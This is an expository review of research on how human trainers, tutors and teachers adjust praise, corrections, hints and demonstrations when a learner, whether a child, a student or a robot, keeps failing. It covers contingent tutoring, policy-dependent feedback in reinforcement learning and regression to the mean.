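# How human trainers change their feedback when a learner keeps failing

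## Kinds of feedback, kinds of failure, and how they are studied

People who teach a child, a dog, a robot or a chatbot change how they respond as the learner improves or fails to improve. Researchers in education, psychology and robotics have studied these changes. They matter in practice because many machine-learning systems use human reactions as their training signal, and a number of the methods assume that the same action would draw the same reaction at any point in training. Here, the *trainer* is the person who gives feedback, and the *learner* is the person, animal or machine that receives it.

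Suppose a household robot is meant to recharge in the living room, but its owner finds it charging in the kitchen. The owner might say "Bad robot", name the right place ("You should have gone to the living room"), or state a general dislike ("I don't like seeing you in the kitchen"). The last two replies come from *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), in which Sumers, Ho and colleagues built artificial learners that could use comments phrased like ordinary speech.

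"Bad robot" is *evaluative feedback*, a judgement of what the learner did, such as praise, blame, a score, a reward or a punishment. If an experimenter records it as a single number, it is *scalar feedback*. It is easy to give because, as *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, a person can judge a result without knowing how to solve the problem. But the robot learns only that something about the trip was wrong, which could have been the room, the hour, the route or the socket.

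*Corrective feedback* tells the learner what it should have done or should do instead, as in "You should have gone to the living room." Najar and Chetouani (2020) note in *Reinforcement learning with human advice* that a correction also implies the action was wrong. So a trainer who moves from "bad" to "the living room" still judges the action, but now also indicates the right one.

*Descriptive feedback* is information about the task or the goal that holds beyond a single attempt. For example, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" will still apply tomorrow, when the robot enters the kitchen for some other reason, but it doesn't specify where the robot should charge.

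Sumers and colleagues define the difference precisely by which features of the world each reply is about. A judgement applies to everything the learner did on that attempt. A correction applies to the features of whichever action the trainer names, and a description applies only to the feature the trainer mentions, here the kitchen.

The owner could also say nothing and carry the robot to the living-room socket. This is a *demonstration*, in which the trainer performs all or part of the task for the learner to copy. Demonstrations are concrete, but Baraka, Idrees and colleagues observe in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that they can be inconvenient to give and that the trainer must be able to do the task. Corrections require the trainer to spot the error and put it into words. A trainer's switch from one kind of feedback to another may therefore reflect what the trainer can manage as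 well as what the learner needs.

### One kind, many names

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to organize the field's vocabulary. It surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. One dimension is intent. A person may intend to evaluate, instruct or describe, but feedback can also be unintentional, such as an involuntary grimace. Corrections and demonstrations both instruct, but a correction refers to an attempt the trainer has just seen, while a demonstration stands by itself and usually covers a whole run of the task. Metz and colleagues call descriptive feedback "a weakly defined term" and tie it to features (kitchens, wooden surfaces) rather than particular occasions, which roughly fits the definition above.

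In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked people to describe in free text how they would help a robot, then grouped the answers into kinds of feedback. The groups included the familiar kinds and one more, *withholding*, where the trainer deliberately does nothing to let the learner try alone or to see whether it has learned.

| Study | Judging the attempt | Saying what to do instead | Informing about the task | Performing the task |
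|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | evaluative | imperative | descriptive | counted as imperative |
| Metz and colleagues | evaluative | corrective | descriptive | demonstrative |
| Najar and Chetouani | evaluative feedback, critique | corrective or instructive feedback | general advice | demonstration |
| Baraka and colleagues | evaluation | correction | no separate kind | demonstration |
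| Hilpert and colleagues | evaluative feedback | corrective advice | information sharing | demonstration |

Some terms are easy to misread because their meanings vary between papers. "Advice" has meant instructions, judgements and, in rare cases, demonstrations. Najar and Chetouani apply "guidance" to future actions and "feedback" to past ones, but many studies of trainers don't make this distinction, and corrective feedback as defined here covers both. In *Evaluating Feedback Strategies for Virtual Human Trainers* (Shang, Arif and Kallmann, 2020), "correctness feedback" means that the trainer puts the learner's wrongly sorted items into the right order, rather than judging them right or wrong.

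Even the definition of "demonstration" varies between studies. Najar and Chetouani require the trainer to carry out the task. Hilpert and colleagues also count a written description of the whole movement, such as "position the robot behind the bottle of pills and shove it backwards", which would be an instruction under Najar and Chetouani's stricter definition. A comparison of how often people demonstrate in two studies therefore depends on how each study defines the term.

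### A hard case: "not the yellow ones"

In the experiment by Sumers and colleagues, a learner steers a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher, who alone can see what the shapes are worth, sends chat messages. For example, after the learner collects the shapes in a corner that contains some yellow triangles, the teacher might write "not the yellow ones".

The message could be a correction, meaning that the learner should have left those objects alone. Sumers and colleagues count feedback about what the learner should *not* have done as imperative. The message could also be a description, meaning that yellow objects are bad wherever they appear. One of their examples of descriptive feedback is "I think Yellow is bad." A learner that takes the message as a correction lowers the value it assigns to all of those objects' features, including triangles, while one that takes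 it as a description lowers only the value of yellow.

A workable test is whether the trainer would still stand by the sentence on the next level, with new objects in new places. In this game the trainer would, because each trainer's colours keep their meaning throughout, so "descriptive" is the better label. The same words would be a correction if a parent said them about a single plate of berries because the yellow ones on it were unwashed.

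The message is also at best a partial correction, because it rules out yellow without saying which colour to take instead. With only two colours on the screen, ruling out yellow would identify the other one, but the game has three, so two options remain.

Such cases affect the counts. Sumers and colleagues labelled 685 messages from pilot experiments and trained a simple classifier on them, which scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the labels. The classifier uses only single words and pairs of words, so it cannot take into account what lay in the corner. It is probably good enough to detect a large shift between kinds of feedback, but its counts are weak evidence of small differences.

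### Four things called failure

The word "failure" needs the same treatment. The charging robot might fail in any of these ways:

- **A single error.** It nearly always finds the living room, but tonight it went to the kitchen.
- **A low score.** It gets the room right one night in four.
- **A decline.** It was right all last week and has been wrong most of this week.
- **The same failure repeated with no progress.** It has gone to the kitchen every night for a fortnight, whatever the owner tried.

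The last of these also involves a low score, but a learner can score low without it, by making a different mistake each time or while improving.

Decent evidence suggests that the distinction matters to trainers. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people short videos of a robot preparing salad, some containing a single error. When people could choose between instructing and evaluating the robot, they instructed significantly more often when there was an error and evaluated when the robot succeeded. A low success rate can have a different effect, making people less likely to correct failures. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm placing shapes into holes and let them correct its course by hand. The arm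 was set to succeed unaided on 25% of 64 trials for half of them and 75% for the other half. People left 11.3% of impending failures uncorrected with the less successful arm, compared with 2.8% with the more successful one.

Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse, reasoning that people would trust a good robot and let its mistakes slip by. They now suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. This is a guess made after the results were in, though a reasonable one. (The two experiments also differ in that clicking a button is much less work than pushing a robot arm.)

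A learner's single errors and its overall level can affect a teacher's trust differently, as they can with feedback. *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* reports an experiment in which 139 people experienced teaching trainee robots. Their perceptions of the robots improved as the robots did, but even a small error could badly damage their trust.

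The clearest evidence on decline comes from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). Trainers tended to approve of a virtual dog's mediocre move if the dog had behaved badly before, and to disapprove of the same move if it had behaved well.

Repeated failure with no progress has had the least attention. Hilpert and colleagues found that people distinguished a consistent failure ("it seems to wonder around aimlessly", one wrote) from an occasional one, and failure at the task from falling short of the robot's own past performance. But these categories describe only what the trainer perceives, and a failure the trainer doesn't notice can repeat for a long time without changing the trainer's behaviour. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, simulated learners that could never master a sorting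 task, for example because they lacked one of the features the sorting rule depended on. Simulated trainers who got no sign of what the learner expected badly overestimated its ability. When the learner signalled its guess before each example, the more sophisticated simulated trainers could estimate its ability almost perfectly, and so tell when further teaching was pointless.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

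Researchers ran several of these experiments because they wanted to train machines by *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a program learns from numerical scores of its performance.

Each evening, the charging robot's battery runs low and it goes to either the kitchen or the living room to charge. At first it chooses the kitchen with probability 80% and the living room with probability 20%. These probabilities are its *policy*, its current rule for how likely it is to take each action in each situation. A programmer also writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Here, charging in the kitchen gets −1 and charging in the living room gets +1. The robot tries to maximize the long-run total of these numbers.

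Each time the battery runs low, the robot picks a room according to its policy and receives a number, which the learning program uses to adjust the policy. After a −1, the probability of choosing the kitchen drops a little, perhaps to 75%. After enough evenings, the robot almost always goes to the living room.

In this example the kitchen is worth −1 on the first evening and −1 on the fortieth, even though the robot's policy has changed in between. A human owner's feedback can change. The owner might say "bad" the first time, "no, the living room" the third time and nothing the tenth, or might cheer the first visit to the living room and ignore the thirtieth. *Policy-dependent feedback* is feedback that changes with how the learner has been behaving, even when the action is the same. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that trainers' numbers are less like a fixed reward than like the *advantage*,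 which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does in the same situation. A program that treats these numbers as a fixed reward function can learn the wrong lesson from them.

### The experimental tools

The most natural design pairs a human trainer with a human learner and records what happens, as Sumers and colleagues did with 104 pairs over ten levels. But the trainer and learner influence each other. Good teaching improves the learner's performance, which in turn affects the feedback the trainer gives, so it is hard to tell afterwards which came first. Some learners in that study also ignored their trainers, and some trainers misunderstood the task.

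A *scripted learner* removes that circularity. The experimenters fix its behaviour in advance, so every trainer sees the same successes and failures. MacGlashan and colleagues' dog was scripted, and so was Wang and colleagues' robot arm, although participants were told that it was learning from them in real time and that they would earn more for each success. (Everyone received the full bonus and heard the truth at the end.) The drawback is that the feedback has no effect on the learner. Both of Wang and colleagues' groups spent 64 trials on a robot that never improved, so comparing them shows the effect of a low score but not the effect of being stuck.

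Recordings go a step further, because the trainer knows that the robot on the screen won't respond immediately. Hilpert and colleagues consider this an advantage. They argue that people in live sessions adapt their feedback to a machine that misreads them, whereas their responses to a video show what feedback they would prefer to give. They may be right, but someone advising a recording risks nothing and never finds out if the advice fails.

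Huang and colleagues varied what trainers could say by running two versions of the salad experiment. In the *forced-choice* version, people could either press "good" or "bad", or pick from a short list of instructions such as "move to left" and "open gripper". These responses are easy to count, but the interface didn't allow descriptive feedback, so nobody could explain that dishwasher pods aren't food. In the *free-text* version, people could write anything. The experimenters counted the words in each message and subtracted the length of that person's shortest message to adjust for talkative people, but they acknowledge that a long message may contain little information.

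Sorting messages by kind captures more of their content but also relies on the judgement of the person sorting. In Hilpert and colleagues' study, one investigator did the main coding. Critical discussions with senior researchers, totalling 30 hours, and a workshop of 26 people served as checks.

Finally, a careful experiment includes a *manipulation check*, a test of whether participants noticed the intended difference. In the salad experiment, participants rated the robot's performance in each video from 1 to 5, but only after giving their feedback, so that they wouldn't treat the rating as part of the teaching. If they didn't think pouring out dishwasher pods was worse than failing to grip a cup, then their giving both the same feedback wouldn't show anything about how severity affects teaching.

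### Why time and performance are hard to separate

A learner might score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 over five rounds while the trainer's messages shrink from twenty words to four. The trainer may be writing less because the learner needs less feedback, or because the trainer is tired, bored or has nothing left to say. We can't tell which from those five rounds, because the score rises steadily over time. MacGlashan and colleagues make this point about an older finding that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Either policy-dependent feedback or fatigue would explain it.

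One way to tell whether trainers are tiring or responding to performance is to look for a round where the score falls. If the learner drops to 3 in round four, a tiring trainer should write a still shorter message, while one responding to performance should write a longer one. Another way, used with the virtual dog, is to give trainers different histories and compare their feedback on the same action at the same moment.

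A third method is to hold performance constant and let only time pass, as Wang and colleagues did. Fatigue looks unlikely to be the chief cause of their main result, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the session, and fatigue would have had the opposite effect. It was a serious rival explanation because each correction meant pushing a robot arm, and the poor robot was heading for failure on 48 trials, compared with only 16 for the good one.

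None of these remedies fully solves this problem for repeated failure, because the fifth identical failure always comes later than the first, even if the learner's score never changes. To show that repetition itself changes the feedback, an experiment would need a comparison group of trainers whose learner fails just as often and for just as long, but in a different way each time.

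## Tutors who give more help after each failure

In the 1970s the psychologist David Wood and his colleagues studied how adults teach young children to build a wooden pyramid. The pyramid had 21 blocks, which fit together with pegs and holes to make layers of different sizes, and the child had to stack the layers from largest to smallest. The task was too hard for the children to do alone, but they could manage it with good teaching.

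In 1975 David Wood and David Middleton reported on mothers who taught a task to their own four- and five-year-olds. Mothers who only demonstrated, or only talked, achieved little. The children who later did best by themselves had mothers who gave more specific help after a failure and less specific help after a success, which psychologists call *contingent help*. This was only a correlation, though, and the causation could run the other way, because a child who follows instructions well makes it easier for a mother to judge how much help to give.

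### Five levels of help

In *The Why?*, the text of his 2002 lecture, Wood (2021) grades help by how much it leaves the learner to work out.

| Level | What the tutor does | Example with the pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encourages, or judges in general terms | "You have a go"; "I'm not sure about that" |
| 2 | Names a next step or something to put right | "Why don't you find the next biggest blocks?" |
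| 3 | Names it and also points | The same question, with a finger towards the right blocks |
| 4 | Leaves only a choice between two options | Holding out two blocks for the child to pick from |
| 5 | Performs the next step | Fitting the block while the child watches |

In the terms used earlier, "I'm not sure about that" is evaluative feedback, levels 2 to 4 are mostly corrective and level 5 is a demonstration. No level requires descriptive feedback, so a tutor could go through every level without explaining that the layers get smaller as the pyramid rises. Wood raises this issue elsewhere in the lecture, arguing that a clue which works only for the problem at hand may limit what a child learns, while a more strategic clue can be useful again later.

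Under the strictest version of the rule, the tutor moves up one level of help after each failure and down one after each success, staying between levels 1 and 5, though Wood would let a tutor drop straight from level 3 to level 1. Suppose a child has built the base of the pyramid and now has to find the blocks for the layers above it.

| Attempt | Help before the attempt | What the child does | Next level |
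|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1: "You have a go" | Puts a tiny block on the base | 2 |
| 2 | Level 2: "Find the biggest blocks that are left" | Picks up middle-sized ones | 3 |
| 3 | Level 3: the same words, plus pointing | Finds the right blocks and fits them | 2 |
| 4 | Level 2: "Now find the next biggest" | Picks the wrong size again | 3 |
| 5 | Level 3: the same words, plus pointing | Finds the right blocks | 2 |

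By now the tutor knows that this child can find the blocks when someone points, but not yet from words alone. Wood treats each piece of help as a hypothesis about how much the learner needs, and attempts 2 and 4 are evidence against the hypothesis that words are enough. If the child learned nothing more, the help would keep alternating between levels 2 and 3, and every other attempt would fail. If the child did learn, level 2 would soon work and the tutor would drop to level 1.

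A child who failed every time would get levels 1 to 5 in turn, with a demonstration just before the fifth attempt. After that, the tutor could only demonstrate again. The rule also doesn't depend on what the failures have in common, so a tutor following it would give the same help after five identical mistakes as after five different ones.

### A longer ladder for language learners

*Negative Feedback as Regulation and Second Language Learning* (Aljaafreh and Lantolf, 1994) applied a similar idea to people learning to write in a second language. Its scale of hints runs from implicit to explicit. Suppose a learner has written "Yesterday I go to the library." The tutor first lets the learner look for mistakes alone, then asks whether anything is wrong with the sentence. If the learner can't find the problem, the tutor narrows the search to "I go", then mentions the tense, then offers a clue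 about when the visit took place. The tutor supplies "went" only if these hints fail. The tutor then gives the most explicit help, explaining why the sentence needs the past tense and giving more examples.

The top of this scale is quite different from the top of Wood's. The pyramid tutor's last resort is to perform the step, while the language tutor's is to explain the rule. A writer who keeps failing therefore gets evaluative, then corrective, then descriptive feedback, roughly in that order. (In the chat game from the previous section, where learners tended to improve, trainers moved from description towards evaluation.)

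Learners don't move steadily down the scale, either. Lantolf and Aljaafreh, in *Second language learning in the zone of proximal development*, report that learners slip back as well as advance, and that the slips appear both in their writing and in how often they need help. So a tutor who has been giving fainter hints must be ready to make them more explicit again when performance declines. None of this shows that a long series of hints teaches better than supplying "went" at the start.

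### How often adults follow the rule

Wood calls contingent teaching "an ideal that is almost impossible to achieve in practice". He observes that when a child doesn't understand, tutors often repeat what they have just said and add more detail, which makes the message harder to follow. A contingent tutor has to remember how much help came before and resist the urge to take over.

It isn't always clear what counts as a failure. A tutor may tell a child to find the biggest blocks, and the child may instead fit two small ones together correctly. The child hasn't followed the instruction but has made progress. Wood would drop his own goal and help with the child's, unless the big blocks had to come first.

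Sun and Rao (2012), in *Scaffolding Interactions With Preschool Children*, studied adults who had not been told to follow the rule. They filmed 57 five-year-olds in Beijing, each working once with their mother and once with a teacher. The tasks were a 20-piece jigsaw and a subtraction problem such as 23 − 9. Sun and Rao graded the adults' help on a five-level scale much like Wood's and tracked how the level changed from one turn to the next.

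| What the child had just done | Same level | More specific | Less specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed once | 55% | 26% | 15% |
| Failed twice in a row | 50% | 32% | 16% |
| Not responded once | 57% | 31% | 10% |
| Not responded twice in a row | 39% | 45% | 12% |
| Succeeded once | 44% | 16% | 35% |
| Succeeded twice in a row | 40% | 16% | 38% |

The adults usually didn't adjust their help, but when they did, they tended to adjust it in the direction Wood recommends. They gave more specific help about a quarter of the time after a single failure and about a third of the time after a second consecutive failure, a small but statistically significant increase. Silence had a larger effect, although the 45% figure for two silences in a row is rough because these were rare (4.1% of turns).

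Sun and Rao also counted how often the adults followed a stricter version of the rule, which required the level to change in the right direction by a moderate amount. The adults followed it 9% of the time after one success or failure and 34% after two in a row. That increase is much larger than the table suggests, and Sun and Rao don't explain the difference, so the simpler counts seem safer to rely on.

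Afterwards, more than 60% of the mothers and 90% of the teachers said they had stayed at the same level to check whether the child had understood. Waiting is sensible because one failure could be a slip, and a second is better evidence that the instruction was too hard. This also suggests that adults respond to recent failures and not just the latest attempt. Wood's rule accounts for earlier failures only through the current level of help.

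This is the closest any of these tutoring studies comes to measuring the effect of repeated failure. But two failures is a short run, and Sun and Rao counted any two in a row, even if the child's mistakes were different. They also did not control when children failed, so a second failure may be more likely on a harder piece of the jigsaw, where an adult would give more help anyway.

### Does contingent teaching work better?

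More specific help makes the next step easier. In Sun and Rao's study, children succeeded more often after more specific instructions. But a child who puts a jigsaw piece where an adult is pointing hasn't necessarily learned to do jigsaws, so the test of learning is how well the child does alone.

Wood, Heather Wood and Middleton ran that test in 1978. A tutor taught the pyramid task to 32 children in four groups of eight, using a different style with each group. The first group received contingent help, the second only demonstrations, and the third only verbal instruction. The fourth was taught in a style called "swing", which combined demonstration with talk but did not adapt to the child. The children who received contingent help were significantly more successful when they later worked alone.

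The education writer Carl Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, gives the original effect sizes as *d* = 3.25 to 5.69, where *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. If scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 3.25 would mean that a random child from the contingent group would outscore a random child from the comparison group about 99 times in 100. Hardly anything in education works that well, and with eight children in each group, the estimate could easily have been far too high.

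No one published a direct replication for over 45 years. Then Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, using the same four styles. They preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Contingent help made no difference to how well the children did alone. Hendrick adds that it also made no difference to how efficiently or independently they worked, and that the statistical tests gave strong evidence of no effect, rather than merely failing to find one.

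The new tutors were only slightly less accurate at following the rule than those in 1978, at 68.9% compared with 70%, according to Smit and colleagues. Even under good conditions, with trained tutors trying to follow a script, almost a third of their interventions departed from it.

Wood suggested to Smit that young children's surroundings have changed a lot since the 1970s. They surely have, but that should have affected all four groups. According to Hendrick, only the contingent group performed very differently from its 1978 counterpart, while the other three performed much as before. The eight children in the original contingent group had made far more attempts at the task than the children in the new study. The simpler explanation is that eight unusually keen children happened to be in that group.

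In a master's thesis, *Is it Instruction or Feedback*, Marinus (2024) examined videos of 80 children from the replication to see whether the amount of feedback matters more than the teaching style. Teaching style affected how much feedback the children received, but the amount of feedback didn't predict how well they performed.

All four groups received some kind of teaching, so the replication doesn't show that help is useless. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit likewise says the study doesn't rule out benefits from *scaffolding*, the broader practice of giving temporary support and withdrawing it as the learner improves. But the simple rule of giving more help after failure and less after success has lost its main experimental support, at least for three-year-olds with this toy. The experiment varied the style of teaching,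 not how often a child failed, so we can't tell from it whether the rule helps the children who get stuck.

### What to add to "wrong"

Contingent teaching changes how much help a learner gets, but the kind of information may matter more. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach reported in 2019 that people learn less from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right. Each question had only two possible answers, so both kinds of feedback identified the correct one, but people seemed to stop paying attention when they failed.

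*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments, with 1,306 participants, on when failure feedback harms learning. Some changed the wording so that the feedback was about "the answer" rather than "your answer", and another led participants to expect an easy task or a hard one. The harm occurred in all of these versions.

In the last study, the task depended on a rule, and participants received brief instructions on the rule after the feedback. There was no longer any evidence that failure feedback was harmful, and in some conditions people who had failed learned new material better than those who had succeeded.

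The brief rule is descriptive feedback, and the result is decent evidence that such an explanation can help people learn after a failure. However, the last study also used a different task from the earlier ones, so the results don't cleanly compare "wrong" alone with "wrong" plus a rule. Participants also received feedback on their answers to a set of questions, not on the same failure over and over, and someone who has already heard the rule four times may get little from a fifth explanation.

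### Hints after many failed submissions

Programming courses are useful for studying longer runs of failure because students can keep resubmitting a program until it works. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, analysed 6,693 submissions by 215 students at a US university. Every submission received a pass or fail on each test in a fixed set. After a failing submission, some students got only these results, while others also got either an input that should break their program or a short hint about what was wrong, without any suggested code. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the inputs and hints.

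The extra feedback made very little difference in the short run. The next submission passed more tests than the one before in 31.4% of cases with no AI feedback, 32.7% with a breaking example and 34.5% with a hint. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Hints looked better over a whole problem. Students who received them had about 2.3 times the odds of eventually solving a problem they had first got wrong. For a student with a 50% chance of success, that would mean a rise to about 70%. The breaking examples had no clear benefit, perhaps because only 66% of them were valid. Because feedback appeared only after failures, Heickal and Lan treat all of these results as associations, not proof that the hints caused the success.

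Results became more erratic at later submissions. Heickal and Lan suggest that the feedback was having less effect by then and that students may have been trying things at random. This may be right, but the students who reach a seventh submission are not typical, because those who found the hints useful have mostly solved the problem and left. The average benefit could therefore shrink even if the hints stayed as useful to each student as they were at the start.

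The hints weren't contingent on the student's earlier failures, either. Each time, the model received the problem, the student's current code and the same prompt. It had no record of earlier attempts or hints, so a student who hadn't fixed the bug could get much the same hint again. A human tutor following Wood's rule would have given a more specific one. The study therefore provides some evidence about what happens when help stays at one level as failures accumulate, but none about whether increasing the help would have worked better.

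### When help may be too much

Failing learners who are given more help may come to rely on it. Hendrick reports that in the replication of the pyramid experiment, some children asked for more help immediately after getting some. They may just have wanted the pyramid finished, even though the tutor wanted them to become independent. Smit told Hendrick that some well-intended help is actually a form of control.

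In *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, Wood and Wood (1999) looked for signs of over-reliance on help in 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 who were using a computer program to learn to expand expressions such as (*x* + *n*)² into *x*² + 2*nx* + *n*². The program had five levels of hints. It moved up a level if the pupil asked for more help and down a level after a success, and unlike some tutors, it followed this rule exactly. But apart from general feedback on each step, it gave help only when a pupil asked for it.

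Wood and Wood divided the pupils into two groups by their scores on an algebra test taken beforehand. Among the 20 who knew less, those who tended to ask for help rather than risk an error learned more, even after allowing for differences in test scores (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Among the 22 who knew more, the correlation was −0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group. Pupils in this group who waited longer before asking for help did learn more (a correlation of 0.59).

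Some evidence supports the worry about dependence, but mainly for learners who already know a fair amount and might have worked out the answer if they had waited. Even for them, the evidence is only a correlation, and learners who wait may simply be more thoughtful.

One pupil, Hazel, asked for help continually, even on the simplest steps, and made only one error. She seemed clearly dependent on help, but she eventually stopped asking for it and went on to make one of the largest gains in the study.

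Tulis and Dresel (2024), in *Effects on and consequences of responses to errors*, found that support after errors can make people more persistent, despite worries that it does the opposite. University students worked through four sections of a computer lesson on research methods, with a quiz after each section and up to two chances to repeat it if they made errors. Persistence was the share of these chances that a student took. In an experiment with 67 students, prompts about how to respond to errors, shown right after the error feedback, made students more persistent. In another, with 195 students, those who had read beforehand that errors interfere with learning persisted less.

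These experiments show that some kinds of support can make people keep going. But the prompts didn't give away any answers, so a tutor who demonstrates every step might still have the opposite effect. Tulis and Dresel also didn't vary how many times students failed.

Too little help may be the greater danger for the pupils who struggle most. In Wood and Wood's study, pupils who knew less made twice as many errors as those who knew more, but they asked for help after only 11% of their errors, compared with 27% for the other group. When they did ask for help, both groups then succeeded about 60% of the time.

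Max came closest of the pupils to being stuck, at one point making 13 errors in a row. He asked for help quite often but repeatedly abandoned problems, and he was among those in the weaker group who learned least. Wood and Wood couldn't tell whether the help hadn't worked or he had needed more than he was willing to ask for. They suggest that the program could offer a pupil like Max help after an error, without waiting for him to ask.

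## Praise, blame and consolation when a learner does badly

Tutors who give more help after a failure must also decide whether to scold the learner, withhold praise or offer comfort. Their choice depends partly on why they think the learner failed and what effect they expect blame to have.

### The flight instructors

Psychologists once advised the instructors at a flight school to praise every well-executed manoeuvre. After trying this for a while, the instructors objected that trainees usually did worse on the attempt after high praise. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tell this story in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, drawing on the experience of one of them. In their later version, quoted by Decision Science News, the instructors had also scolded trainees after poor landings, and they concluded that harsh words help people learn and that praise does harm.

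The instructors had probably seen a real pattern, but their conclusion doesn't follow from it. A landing depends partly on luck, such as a gust of wind at the wrong moment. An exceptionally good landing usually involves some good luck, which probably won't recur, so the next landing is likely to be worse. For the same reason, the landing after a terrible one is likely to be better. This tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones is called *regression to the mean*.

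Suppose the instructors mark each landing out of 100. If a trainee's average mark is *m* and the latest mark is *x*, the expected next mark is

E[next] = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

where *r* is the share of the gap between *x* and *m* that carries over to the next attempt. If *r* is 1, all of it carries over and there is no regression. If *r* is 0, none of it does. Lane, in *Regression Toward the Mean*, illustrates pure chance with a simulation of 25 people predicting 12 coin flips each. One of them got 10 right, but the best forecast for that person's next 12 flips is still 6.

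For a trainee with *m* = 50 and *r* = 0.3, the average mark after a landing that scores 30 is 50 + 0.3 × (−20) = 44. After a 70, it is 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 56. An instructor who scolds every 30 and praises every 70 will therefore see marks rise by an average of 14 after scolding and fall by an average of 14 after praise, even if the feedback has no effect.

Learning and regression can happen together. A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Mean and Regressive* (2010), a blog post about the story, objects that trainee pilots' results aren't random because they are learning. But if practice adds 2 marks per attempt, the averages become 46 and 58, and scolding still looks much better than praise. Practice would have to add 14 marks per attempt to cancel the drop after a 70, and Kahneman and Tversky note that pilots progress slowly from one manoeuvre to the next.

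To find out whether scolding works, the instructors would have to let some bad landings pass without comment and compare the landings that follow. If the next landings averaged 44 with or without a scolding, the scolding did nothing. If they averaged 48 after a scolding and 44 without one, the scolding added 4 marks.

Few people think of regression to the mean. When Kahneman and Tversky put the instructors' complaint to psychology graduate students who had studied regression thoroughly, none mentioned it. Some suggested that praise made the pilots overconfident, and others doubted the instructors' impressions.

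Kahneman and Tversky conclude that, because we usually praise good behaviour and punish bad, "we are most often rewarded for punishing others, and punished for rewarding". If this lesson strongly shaped behaviour, we might expect teachers to blame more than they praise, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *The Effects of Feedback and Performance of the Shapee* (Agnew, 1988), a master's thesis, reviews the classroom studies. Early ones found more disapproval than approval, but three later ones, which also counted gestures, found the opposite. In another study, teachers usually gave neither response. They responded positively to only 10% of the occasions when children did as they were told, and negatively to 12% of the occasions when they didn't.

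Regression therefore explains well why people overrate harsh words, but less well how often they use them. It also applies only to an attempt that is unusually bad *for that learner*. A learner stuck at 30 has an average of 30, so the formula predicts another 30 whatever the value of *r*, and the trainer sees no improvement to wrongly credit to scolding. Regression therefore cannot be why a trainer keeps scolding through a long run of identical failures.

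### Withholding reward during a decline

Agnew's experiment tested whether trainers become reluctant to reward a learner whose performance is getting worse. The trainers were 200 undergraduates on a behavioural psychology course, and the learner was a computer animal called Sidney Slug. Sidney crossed the screen from left to right in a series of moves, each in one of 19 directions between straight up (0°) and straight down (180°). The students had to teach it to move only straight to the right (90°).

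The students trained Sidney by *shaping*, which means rewarding moves that come closer to the target and raising the standard as the learner improves. Pressing a key within a second of a move sounded a beep and made similar moves more likely. Students could not punish Sidney. The instructions were to reward 70–80% of all moves, and the program was set up so that shaping required a rate above 67%.

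Early in the second crossing, the program ignored the students' rewards and ran a short script in which Sidney repeated its last move, then made six bad ones. In the *steady decline* condition, each bad move was 15° worse than the one before, so if Sidney had been moving at 80°, it would go on to 65°, 50°, 35°, 20°, 5° and 0°. In the *single drop* condition, the first bad move was 20° worse and Sidney then repeated it five times, so from 80° it would move at 60° six times.

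Agnew combined these two conditions with three levels of information for the trainer, in a 2 × 3 design with 25 students in each group. Some students heard nothing about how often they were giving rewards. Others saw their reward percentage after each crossing, with a reminder if it was below 70%. A third set also got prompts in the middle of a crossing, though not during the six bad moves. The other 50 students were in two control groups, where Sidney followed no script.

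| Information for the trainer | Steady decline: moves rewarded in first crossing → bad moves | Single drop: moves rewarded in first crossing → bad moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% → 19% | 60% → 20% |
| Percentage after each crossing | 50% → 19% | 54% → 39% |
| Percentage and prompts | 63% → 27% | 65% → 44% |

The control groups rewarded 70% and 73% of the moves at the same point in the task, so the drop in rewards isn't just an effect of the second crossing. Every group became more reluctant to give rewards when Sidney got worse, and on average the reluctance was greater during a steady decline than after a single drop. During a steady decline, information about their own reward rate made no reliable difference to how students gave rewards. After a single drop, students with that information gave about twice as many rewards as those without it, but still far fewer than they had been instructed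 to give.

Agnew regards this reluctance as a mistake. When a learner slips, a good shaper lowers the standard for a while, because a learner who gets no reward may get even worse or give up. But the students had a reasonable case for holding back. The same instruction sheet told them to favour moves close to due east, and rewarding a move towards the top of the screen would make such moves more likely. They had only one key, so they could show disapproval only by not pressing it.

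It is also unclear whether they were reacting to the decline or just to bad moves. In an earlier experiment with the same program, Agnew and two colleagues found that students without feedback mostly rewarded moves within about 30° of due east and ignored the rest. Someone with that fixed standard would stop rewarding Sidney at 50° regardless of the earlier moves. A trainer who compared each move with Sidney's recent ones, as the trainers of the virtual dog seemed to do, would also stop at first, but after a single drop should start rewarding Sidney again as the worse move became normal. Agnew averaged over all six moves, so the results don't show whether this happened.

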